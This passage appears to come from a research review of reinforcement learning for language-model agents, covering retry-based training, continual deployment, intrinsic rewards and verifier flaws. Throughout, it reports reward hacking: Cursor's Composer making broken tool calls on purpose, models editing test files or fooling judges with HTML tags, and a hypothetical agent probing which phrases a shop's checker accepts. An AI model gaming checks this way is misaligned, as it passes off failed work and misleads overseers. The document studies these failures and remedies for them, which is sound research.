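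Ordinary training would give a failed attempt no reward. LaMer also credits it with what later attempts earn. If $g^{(n)}$ is the reward earned within attempt $n$, the total for that attempt is

$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)},$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 0.6. Suppose the agent fails twice and then earns 1. The second attempt receives 0.6 and the first receives 0.36. In MineSweeper, for instance, an unlucky click that reveals where a mine lies can earn credit if it helps the agent win the next game. The agent still has reason to succeed at once, because an immediate success is worth the full 1. Unlike RetroAgent, LaMer can give credit to failures without asking the agent to score its own progress.

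Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the same model trained with GiGPO on single attempts. Both training runs used the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Benchmark | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
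| WebShop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

With only one attempt, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on MineSweeper and WebShop, so GiGPO would be the better choice for a shopper who can order only once. LaMer does better when the agent can fail safely and find out that it has failed.

The GiGPO results are also stronger evidence of premature convergence than anything in the RetroAgent experiments. If its attempts on WebShop had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, GiGPO would have solved about 98 per cent of tasks in three tries. It solved only 75.2 per cent, so it must have failed on mostly the same tasks each time. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO agent did not show this pattern on WebShop. The two studies used different models and training settings, so these seem to affect how narrow an agent's behaviour becomes on the benchmark.

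It is unclear how much LaMer learns from its failures, because its attempts were also more varied than those of the agents trained on single attempts, and variety alone makes a retry more likely to work. The reflections did contribute something, since agents trained with only the reflections solved 56.4 per cent of Sokoban tasks, compared with 34.8 per cent for agents trained with only the record of earlier attempts. A stricter control would let the trained LaMer agent retry without its notes. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a control of this kind for another memory system. The adapting agent and the control share a first attempt, and the control then retries with its memory unchanged.

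Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on harder tasks and new kinds of task. With the largest number of boxes or mines, it still beat ordinary training by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, they trained agents on four kinds of household chore and tested them on two others. Success rose from 58.1 to 81.0 per cent on tasks that involved cooling an object, and from 36.0 to 50.2 per cent on tasks that involved placing two objects. These results support the claim that agents trained to explore are less brittle, but the environment never changed between attempts, so the agents' notes never went out of date. Training took about twice as long because the attempts at a task have to run one after another.

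*MAGE* (2026) applies a similar method to games against other agents and trains against a varied pool of opponents. It succeeded in 67.2 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, compared with 60.2 per cent for LaMer.

Like RetroAgent, LaMer would train the agent on any mistakes the verifier makes. If the agent uses its first attempt to discover which phrases the shop's checker accepts, and in its second buys a leaking shoe whose listing contains them, training rewards both attempts. Jiang and colleagues did not test for this.

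### An agent that selects its own weight updates

Vetcha and Liu (2026) present SOLAR as an agent for lifelong learning. It adapts by modifying its own weights and uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. For a new task, a separate network reads 128 unlabelled examples and generates a set of small additions to the model's weights. The language model then proposes a way to improve on them, chosen from a hand-compiled list. It might propose 25 steps of further training on the examples, or a blend of two sets of additions. Some options combine the answers of several versions of the model instead of training it further.

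The system applies the proposal and measures accuracy. A proposal earns a reward of 1 if it improves accuracy and 0 otherwise, and the model is then fine-tuned on the successful proposals. Vetcha and Liu ran two rounds with 15 proposals each. They have completed only the stage in which the model chooses a single modification from the list. In later stages, they plan to have the model combine several modifications or invent new ones.

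SOLAR averaged 59.5 per cent on five tests of common-sense reasoning, against 49.0 per cent for the best alternative. On five tests in other areas, including mathematics and code, it averaged 34.1 per cent, against 26.8. A small model can therefore benefit from a search over ways to adapt it, but the results are weak evidence of lifelong learning because every test was a fixed set of questions. Vetcha and Liu did not report results on a sequence of changing tasks, or measure whether adapting to one task harmed performance on another. They also tested question answering, not agents acting over many steps.

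### Forgetting and instability

Repeated weight changes can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) reports this in the training of language model agents. The method relies on the model to follow written instructions for evaluating and improving its actions. As training continued, the model became worse at following them, and the score eventually fell to zero in every run. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the collapse, but the extra training this allowed improved final performance only a little. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training before the problem became noticeable.

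Models do not always forget old tasks when they learn new ones. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models, which take images and instructions as input, on one task after another and found little forgetting. Removing any one of several features of the set-up, including reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts, brought forgetting back. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) offers an explanation based on language models trained in successive stages. In supervised training, examples of old tasks disappear when the data change. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, so it keeps practising old behaviour as long as that behaviour earns reward.

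*Nemotron-Cascade* also notes that forgetting may return when a new reward conflicts sharply with an old one on similar requests, such as when the model is rewarded first for detailed answers and later for brief ones. A deployed agent could easily face this conflict, because its users and owners can change their minds about what they want.

### The case for continual deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed reinforcement learning should nevertheless be continual. Developers usually train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance becomes too poor. Behdin and colleagues object to this practice when the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy and continues to receive a reward signal after deployment. They call this *measurable deployment*.

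In such a setting, they argue, the world will keep changing from what the agent learned in training. The agent's own actions change its environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Outside conditions shift, the designers revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. No fixed policy can stay optimal under these changes, so the problem is continual in Abel and colleagues' sense, and the best agents will keep learning from the signal.

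The conclusion is about the best agents, so it doesn't imply that any particular method of continual training would do better than a fixed policy. A method that forgets or collapses could do much worse. Behdin and colleagues therefore also point to systems already in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers collect feedback and release a new model within about two hours. The developers reported 21 per cent fewer suggestions and a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes over the same number of requests, programmers accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit would be fewer unwanted suggestions.

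The ride-sharing company Lyft provides better evidence. From 2021 it matched drivers to riders with a system that learned from outcomes in real time. Lyft alternated between the old and new policies to measure the difference, and estimated that the new one brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and improved pickup times. Neither case involves a language model agent working through a long task.

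Behdin and colleagues answer several objections:

- *Companies already retrain their models.* They accept that this is a form of adaptation, but people usually decide when it happens, and the agent might find a better moment itself.
- *A well-trained policy will generalise.* Broad training gives the agent a good start, in their view, but covers only conditions that training anticipated. They leave open whether adaptation through context would be enough.
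- *Some tasks never change.* They agree that a program which has solved checkers needs no further learning. But a robot arm that repeats one movement seems equally stable until its joints wear.
- *Fixed policies are safer because developers can test them thoroughly.* They reply that a fixed policy becomes less safe as the world changes, and recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

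The reply about safety shows that a fixed policy also has risks, but not that these are greater than the risks of a policy that keeps adapting. A developer who replaces a model every two hours has little time to test each version.

Another objection is that the reward may be rare, delayed or misleading. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the signal exists and "can be trusted", but a reward that has been over-optimised can no longer be trusted. They give click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback, yet each is a proxy. People click on misleading headlines, and a programmer may accept code that contains a bug.

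A developer also can't rely on checking the signal once before deployment, because a proxy that tracks the true objective fairly well at first can track it poorly as training continues. Stopping training early is one protection against this, but an agent that never stops learning loses it unless its developers keep measuring the true objective by some other means or correct the reward as they go.

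Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes reward hacking in Composer, a coding agent that the company trains on live users' responses. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on certain tasks, presumably because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor considers reward hacking a bigger risk in this kind of training than in simulation, but harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done. Each attempted hack then alerts Cursor to a flaw in its training setup. This works less well for a subtle bug than for a broken tool call, which leaves a visible trace. A user may accept the bug and discover it months later, after many more updates have rewarded the same mistake.

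## When the intrinsic reward is itself over-optimised

An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience instead of a verifier, but it is still a proxy for the task performance the designers want. The agent earns reward for novelty, confidence or its own estimate of its progress, and it can over-optimise any of these.

### Agents that watch noise

In the classic example, an agent receives a reward for *prediction error*, the gap between what it expects to see next and what it sees. This should draw it to unfamiliar places, where its predictions are poor. But random static on a screen never becomes predictable, so the agent can earn more by watching the screen than by exploring.

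The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes similar traps for other intrinsic rewards. An agent rewarded for having many different but predictable effects on its surroundings may keep flipping a switch with many settings, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A reward for information gain makes static less attractive, but every throw of a die gives the agent new information, so it could throw dice forever.

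*Learning progress*, which measures how much the agent's predictions improve, is less vulnerable to random noise such as static, because predictions of noise never improve. RetroAgent also rewards progress, but its bonus lacks this protection because it relies on the agent's opinion of its own attempt rather than on predictions that can be compared with what happens next.

Belikov thinks the camping problem is "likely not solvable on agent's side". He suggests combining rewards that have different weaknesses and giving the agent limited energy, so that it has to leave the toy to find food. Both are planned experiments, and he does not report results.

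### Training on a model's own confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also studies language models that learn from their own confidence, using RLVR without correct answers. Some of the rewards tested favour responses to which the model assigns high probability. Another uses a majority vote, in which the model answers the same problem several times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1.

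Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. Suppose each round of training maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy. The new probability is then

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the model initially gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 35 per cent, the right answer gradually disappears.

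He and colleagues call this *sharpening*, because training strengthens preferences the model already has. They state a theorem that if the model's initial majority answer stays the majority and its probability rises at every step, the model will eventually always give that answer. These assumptions are slightly too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. Real updates also go only part of the way to each round's optimum, though in the same direction.

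### Accuracy rises and then falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote in one run and the correct answers in another. Early on, the model trained on the majority vote did as well as the other model or better on three sets of competition problems. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

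They then tested five such rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, but a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learned to answer too briefly. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over all tokens, and the model lowered the average by repeating itself. With majority voting, performance declined more gradually.

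The early gains are easy to explain if the model's most common answer is usually better than a randomly chosen one. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

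Sharpening alone doesn't explain the later collapse. If every problem kept its initial majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the share of problems for which that answer is right. But in some models, almost all the answers rewarded by the vote were eventually wrong, so the majority answers must have changed. This may be because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a habit that produces agreement on many problems can spread to the rest. This would resemble the experiments with flawed verifiers, where most of the damage came from habits that earned reward on many tasks.

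### When the gains last

Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. They found that the policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. They attribute this to a model's ability to memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

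Majority voting may therefore be safe for *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the problems it is about to solve, without seeing the answers. A model trained this way on 40 competition problems improved on both those problems and a separate set, and did not collapse.

He et al. also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. The model still improved on other problems, so it can't have been learning correct answers from the reward. They cite earlier work that attributes such early gains to learning the right output format, which would fit this result. The reward may mainly help a model use abilities it already has.

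How long the gains last also depends on the model. One version of Qwen, already trained on worked solutions, kept receiving mostly accurate rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted a larger improvement from RLVR with correct answers. Developers could therefore use a short run with majority voting to choose a model for further training.

### Rewards from outside the model

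He et al. prefer rewards that do not depend on the model's confidence. Some of these reward the model for predicting the next passage in large collections of text. Others rely on tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as writing computer programs and formal proofs.

The second approach was tested on number puzzles like those in Countdown-Code. The model proposed a solution and then judged whether it was correct, and its verdict set the reward. At around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy exploited them, but accuracy then recovered and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's success rate rose from over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. The approach worked for this model with both judging prompts tested, but for the base model with only one.

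He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, although the model itself judges the answer. That classification makes some sense for an arithmetic puzzle, because the model can check the answer by redoing a short calculation. Self-assessment is probably less reliable when checking a result is as hard as producing it, or when the model lacks the information it needs.

They also argue that external verifiers such as compilers stay equally reliable as models improve, since the verifiers themselves don't get worse. But a fixed rule can become a less accurate measure of the true objective if the policy learns to exploit it. In Countdown-Code, the test file was sound, but some models learned to edit it.

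### Self-assessed progress

In RetroAgent's review, the agent can easily tell, for example, whether it has searched for a product, but it may not know whether it has chosen the right one.

On WebShop, Zhang and colleagues found that the in-context review became steadily less accurate as the policy improved. This is surprising, because the review prompt states whether the attempt succeeded. The same weights produce the review and the actions, but training rewarded only the actions. The model may therefore have become worse at writing reviews, much as the model in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* became worse at following instructions.

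The decline means that the bonus came from an increasingly unreliable judge. It doesn't show that the agent over-optimised its progress score, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare the score with an independent measure throughout training. The score also looks easy to exploit, because one of the four WebShop subtasks is completing the purchase, and an agent might earn credit for buying any product. The bonus is small, which limits the damage.

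In the RL-trained version, which rewards correct verdicts on the outcome, accuracy dipped slightly before step 75, then recovered and continued to rise. But a verdict counts as correct only if it matches the verifier's, so when the verifier accepts a leaking shoe, the review is rewarded only if it calls the purchase a success. An untrained reviewer might have noticed that the shoe was canvas and doubted that it was waterproof. Training discourages such disagreement, which could have alerted the designers to an error.

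Another weakness of the reward for reviewing is that a correct verdict on a failed attempt earns nothing, so a model that always answers "success" would earn the maximum. Its accuracy would equal the agent's success rate and rise as the agent improved. The rise in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence of better judgement. Measuring accuracy separately for successful and failed attempts would show whether judgement had improved.

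### What a self-assessment can know

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is not enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. Their proofs also seem to apply to self-assessment, though this is an inference, as they do not discuss that case.

The model writes each review by reading one of its own attempts, so the review adds no information to the record that the proofs cover. The agent would write the same reviews and receive the same bonuses whichever accepted purchases were really correct, so its reviews can't reliably identify the errors in every possible case. For the same reason, adding the bonus to the reward can't guarantee fewer accepted errors with no loss of correct responses. Training the reviewer on the verifier's verdicts doesn't help, because the record already contains them.

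The argument doesn't apply if the agent sees other evidence of correctness, such as a customer returning the shoes. Like the proofs, it concerns only the worst case. In practice, a model's prior knowledge of shoes or programming may help it recognise errors.

The early results from He and colleagues support this more hopeful view. At first, the majority vote trained the model about as well as the correct answers did, without using them. But the vote became less accurate as training continued to optimise it. A model's prior knowledge may therefore be more useful for monitoring training than as a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used it for monitoring, and found a warning sign in how strongly the model's responses depended on seeing the rubric.

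Rewarding exploration could lead an agent to more accepted errors even if exploration is measured accurately. Suppose an agent finds a better policy once in 1,000 attempts, and an exploitable error equally often. In 800 attempts, it has a 55 per cent chance of finding each. If an exploration bonus doubles both rates, each chance rises to 80 per cent. GRPO reinforces either discovery in the same way. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone never learned to cheat, possibly because they rarely tried it, so more exploration might have led them to learn it.

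### Tying the bonus to task success

One response to these problems is to reward exploration only where it tends to lead to success. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use the combined reward

$$\bar r_t = R^{\text{ext}}_t + \alpha\,\beta(s_t)\,I_t,$$

where $I_t$ is a curiosity bonus based on prediction error and $\alpha$ sets its overall strength. A small neural network chooses the weight $\beta(s_t)$ for each situation $s_t$. It learns to maximise the correlation between the weighted bonus and the extrinsic reward that follows. Watching static rarely leads to success, so its weight should fall.

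Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method in MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds with rare rewards. Agents learned faster and more consistently than with a fixed weight. The experiments did not involve language models.

Judging by its formula, the method seems to have two limitations. Before the agent's first success, every extrinsic reward is zero, so there is no correlation to learn from and the weight stays near its default value. The method therefore helps least during this period, when the agent most needs to explore. It also treats the extrinsic reward as correct. If looking at padded listings often leads to purchases that the verifier wrongly accepts, the method will encourage the agent to explore more of those listings.

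### Adding rewards together

Adding an intrinsic reward to an extrinsic one can also cause problems when both measure exactly what they should. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that can earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. The table gives the average rewards for two ways of answering, calculated from one of the paper's examples.

| Way of answering | Reward for correctness | Reward for brevity | Total |
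|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Careful solution | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The short guess earns more total reward because the model can be brief more reliably than it can be correct. Li and colleagues prove that a model trained with an idealised version of GRPO, which follows the average update, always ends up guessing, even if it initially produces careful solutions more often.

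They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming. One model answered a question about a remainder with just "1", when the correct answer was 4. Others wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed. Reducing the weight of the easier reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

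Extending their example shows why a safe weight is hard to choose. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and brevity is worth $w$, and no answer can be both correct and short. A careful solution is correct with probability $\rho$, so it earns $\rho$ on average. A short guess earns $w$, so it earns more than the careful solution whenever $w > \rho$. A weight of 0.1 is therefore safe for a model that solves half its problems but not for one that solves 5 per cent.

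RetroAgent's bonus is worth at most a tenth as much as success. It seems less likely to cause a similar problem on very hard tasks, because it rewards progress, which often leads to success, unlike a short guess. RetroAgent's largest gain was on Sokoban, where the untrained Qwen model succeeded in only 2.6 per cent of attempts, so there is no sign that the bonus drew the agent away from the task.

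Li and colleagues propose granting the easier reward only when the response also earns the main one. To choose the main reward, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, which was correctness in every setting they tested. When the easier reward was for brevity, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 58.1 per cent of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0 per cent when they added the two rewards together. Its responses were also 44 per cent shorter than after training on correctness alone.

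The same rule would defeat the purpose of RetroAgent's bonus, because an agent that received it only after succeeding would again learn nothing from a group of eight failures. The rule also depends on the main reward being right. If the verifier accepts a short wrong answer, the model receives both rewards.

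## Correcting the reward instead of the agent

RetroAgent and similar methods change how an agent explores, but the verifier still determines which attempts count as successes. A developer who suspects the verifier is wrong can instead correct its errors or limit how far training optimises the reward. The training record doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong, so correcting the errors requires information from outside it.

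### Auditing accepted responses

One source is an audit, which checks whether an accepted response is really correct. The method that Moya and colleagues propose, *projected audit correction*, adds audit results to each training step:

1. The model responds to some prompts and the verifier accepts or rejects each response. From these verdicts, the program estimates $g$, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise acceptance fastest.
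2. An auditor checks some of the accepted responses. From the errors found, the program estimates $h$, the direction that would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest.
3. Moving directly against $h$ would make errors rarer, but it could also lower acceptance, and even make correct responses rarer, because the same weights produce both. The program therefore removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

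$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g.$$

4. The weights move in the direction $g - \lambda h_\perp$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Since $h_\perp$ is perpendicular to $g$, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses:

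$$\dot p_H = g \cdot h - \lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2, \qquad \dot p_G = \lVert g \rVert^2 - g \cdot h + \lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2.$$

The table applies the formulas to the earlier three-response example, in which the correct response, the accepted error and the rejected response had probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and correctness was falling. Its values are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

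| Strength $\lambda$ | Rate of acceptance | Rate of accepted errors | Rate of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.077 | +0.079 | −0.002 |
| 1 | +0.077 | +0.067 | +0.011 |
| 7 | +0.077 | −0.009 | +0.086 |

Even a weak correction raises correctness, but errors become rarer only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.3. Moya and colleagues prove the general result for audits that cover every error. Partial audits also work if the errors they find require much the same change to the weights as the errors they miss.

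In practice, the auditor checks each accepted response with some probability, such as one quarter, and the program then counts each detected error as four. This gives the right direction on average, but it is noisy when there are few audits.

### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tried the correction on a task where a program can compute the right answer. The prompt gives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that turns each digit into a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but is wrong before them, so a model that copies the hint passes.

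They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on example answers. In the main version, 30 per cent of these were correct, 30 per cent copied the hint and 40 per cent ended in the wrong digits. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each. The table shows results on new prompts as percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
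| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

GRPO nearly eliminated correct answers while the reward rose to almost its maximum. The audits reversed this in every run. A second mix of examples, with fewer rejected answers, gave the same pattern (0.5 per cent correct with GRPO and 98.1 per cent with the full correction).

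The projection mattered less than the audits. It sped up learning: after five rounds, 85.0 per cent of answers were correct with it and 65.6 per cent without it. However, the unprojected correction ended about as high. The correction can also take effect when all eight responses to a prompt pass, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal.

The result with a quarter of the responses audited is more useful, and 72 audits per run achieved nearly as much as 293. If an auditor checks every accepted response, the developer knows which are correct and could reward only those, but the results don't include that comparison. Partial auditing may have worked well because almost all the errors came from one habit, copying the hint, so each audit was informative about many other responses. The same number of audits would probably achieve less if every task had its own kind of wrong answer, as in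 Zhang's Python problems.

The conditions were also favourable because the model already answered correctly almost a third of the time, which left correct responses to reinforce, and because the audits were free and exact. A human auditor who mistook a correct response for an error would push the model away from it, and one who always overlooked the same kind of error would leave it uncorrected. When Moya and colleagues audited only a small, fixed set of responses in a simulated bandit, accepted errors remained common.

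### Finding defects before training

Audits during training catch errors after the model has begun to earn reward for them. A developer can look for some of these errors earlier by *fuzzing* the verifier, which means feeding it many deliberately wrong answers and recording which ones pass. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote lenient verifiers containing common programming mistakes and compared them with stricter versions.

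| Verifier | Main defects | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Most effective repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number in the response; ignores contradictory answers; accepts nearby values | 83.2 | Require a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | Checks that required fields exist, but not their values or the name of the tool; ignores extra and duplicate fields | 86.9 | Check the values |
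| Code | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text in place of a returned value | 55.7 | Reject printed text; add hidden tests |

The strict versions accepted none of the same answers. But Ray planted the defects and designed the answers to trigger them, so the percentages don't indicate how often real verifiers fail. In a more informative test of existing software, the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them but could read only 76 of 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A stricter verifier may therefore reject good work in an unexpected format.

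Ray also measured how easily a search could find the defects. In 94 of 100 trials, a program drawing answers from a fixed pool needed at most two tries to find one that the lenient mathematics verifier wrongly accepted. Ray did not train a language model, so the result shows that the errors are easy to find but not how a model would exploit them.

Real test suites have gaps as well. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass a software project's tests without fixing the bug, and then ran each patch alongside the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tests for 22.4 per cent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8 per cent. Some of these differences may be harmless, and Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input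 described in the bug report in only 21.8 per cent of tasks. Still, a more capable model can expose gaps in a test suite that a weaker one misses.

A developer who knows about a hack can also subtract reward for it. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) does this for medical questions, with penalties for revealing the answer too early and for putting the reasoning in the wrong place. Such penalties do not cover hacks that nobody has listed.

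### Does a better reward lead to a better policy?

Removing errors from a verifier is useful only if it improves what the model learns. Helff and colleagues showed that checking answers on renamed puzzles kept shortcuts from spreading. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of verifiers.

Their models explain why a security program allowed or blocked an agent's action. The program decides from ten features, such as the tool and the user's level of authorisation. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

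Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's *selection error*, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained models with about 4 billion parameters, starting from a true score of 0.731:

- The exact score as the reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average.
- A flawed verifier gave credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features can only help with this, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. This verifier's selection error was 0.21.
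- A verifier that checked only whether the model named the right decision had a selection error of 0.50, no better than a coin toss. Nearly every attempt earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing, and the true score ended at 0.714.
- Verifiers that usually ranked explanations correctly did no harm, even if their scores were inexact. One of these was a language model judge.

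The flawed verifier did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the damage varied too much to predict. A developer could therefore use selection error as a warning, but not to calculate how much error is acceptable. Measuring selection error also requires some examples with known true scores, which are scarce in the tasks where developers most need a proxy.

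### Which errors to fix first

A developer who can't fix every error in a verifier needs to know which ones training will amplify. To study this, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model, of about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The accepted wrong answer was different for each problem in one condition and the same for all 64 in another, but the verifier's error rate was the same in both.

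Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, the average was 2.5 per cent when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and 16 per cent when it accepted the same one for all of them. True accuracy was 97.4 per cent in the first case and 84.0 per cent in the second. The results differ because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If the verifier rejects a wrong answer on 63 problems and accepts it on one, training on the 63 also makes that answer less probable on the one. If the verifier accepts it on every problem, nothing makes it less probable. The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

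This comparison holds the error rate constant, unlike the earlier experiments with planted and natural flaws. It supports the explanation that Zhang's weak tests did little harm because no single habit could exploit them. The evidence is limited to a toy model, and the outcomes with a shared wrong answer ranged from 2 to 56 per cent across ten runs. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs strongly amplified the shared error.

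In the same setting, two repairs that removed equally many errors produced true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues advise developers to start with mistakes that the model already repeats across tasks. Frequency also matters within a single task. Suppose a language model gives the correct response with probability 0.2, one accepted error with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.1. Under the simple model with one number per response, the most probable accepted response gains on the others. Making the verifier reject only the rarer error therefore leaves the common error ahead of the correct response and extending its lead, whereas rejecting only the common error puts the correct response ahead.

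### Limiting the pull of the reward

If a developer can't identify the errors, another option is to stop the policy from pursuing the reward too far. The usual method is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If training reached the exact optimum of reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty, the policy would be

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Every accepted response has a reward of 1, so the penalty multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference gives the correct response a probability of 0.2, the accepted error 0.3 and the rejected response 0.5, these become 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27 when $\beta$ = 1. The correct response becomes more likely, but errors still make up 60 per cent of accepted responses. At this ideal end point, a KL penalty would prevent over-optimisation on any given task without removing the errors the model already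 makes. Li and colleagues point out that real training takes a limited number of steps with shared weights, often with little or no penalty, so its result can be quite different from this ideal.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a penalty that doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. They argue that hacks often lie on narrow peaks, where a small change in behaviour loses most of the reward. A judge might, for instance, give a wrong answer high marks only if it has a certain format. With average reward $J$ and weights $\phi$, their method maximises

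$$J(\phi) - \gamma \lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

so training avoids regions where the reward changes steeply with the weights. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and computes it again. On one mathematics task this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

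Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a small language model judge that was given the correct answer, or from a fixed rule that compared the model's answer with the correct one. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Source of reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
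|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, and the larger model almost stopped solving problems. Both penalties prevented that collapse, and the gradient penalty worked better. Ackermann and colleagues ran the larger model only once per setting. But for both sizes, replacing the judge with the rule helped more than keeping the judge and adding either penalty. Where an exact check exists, correcting the reward seems to be the better remedy.

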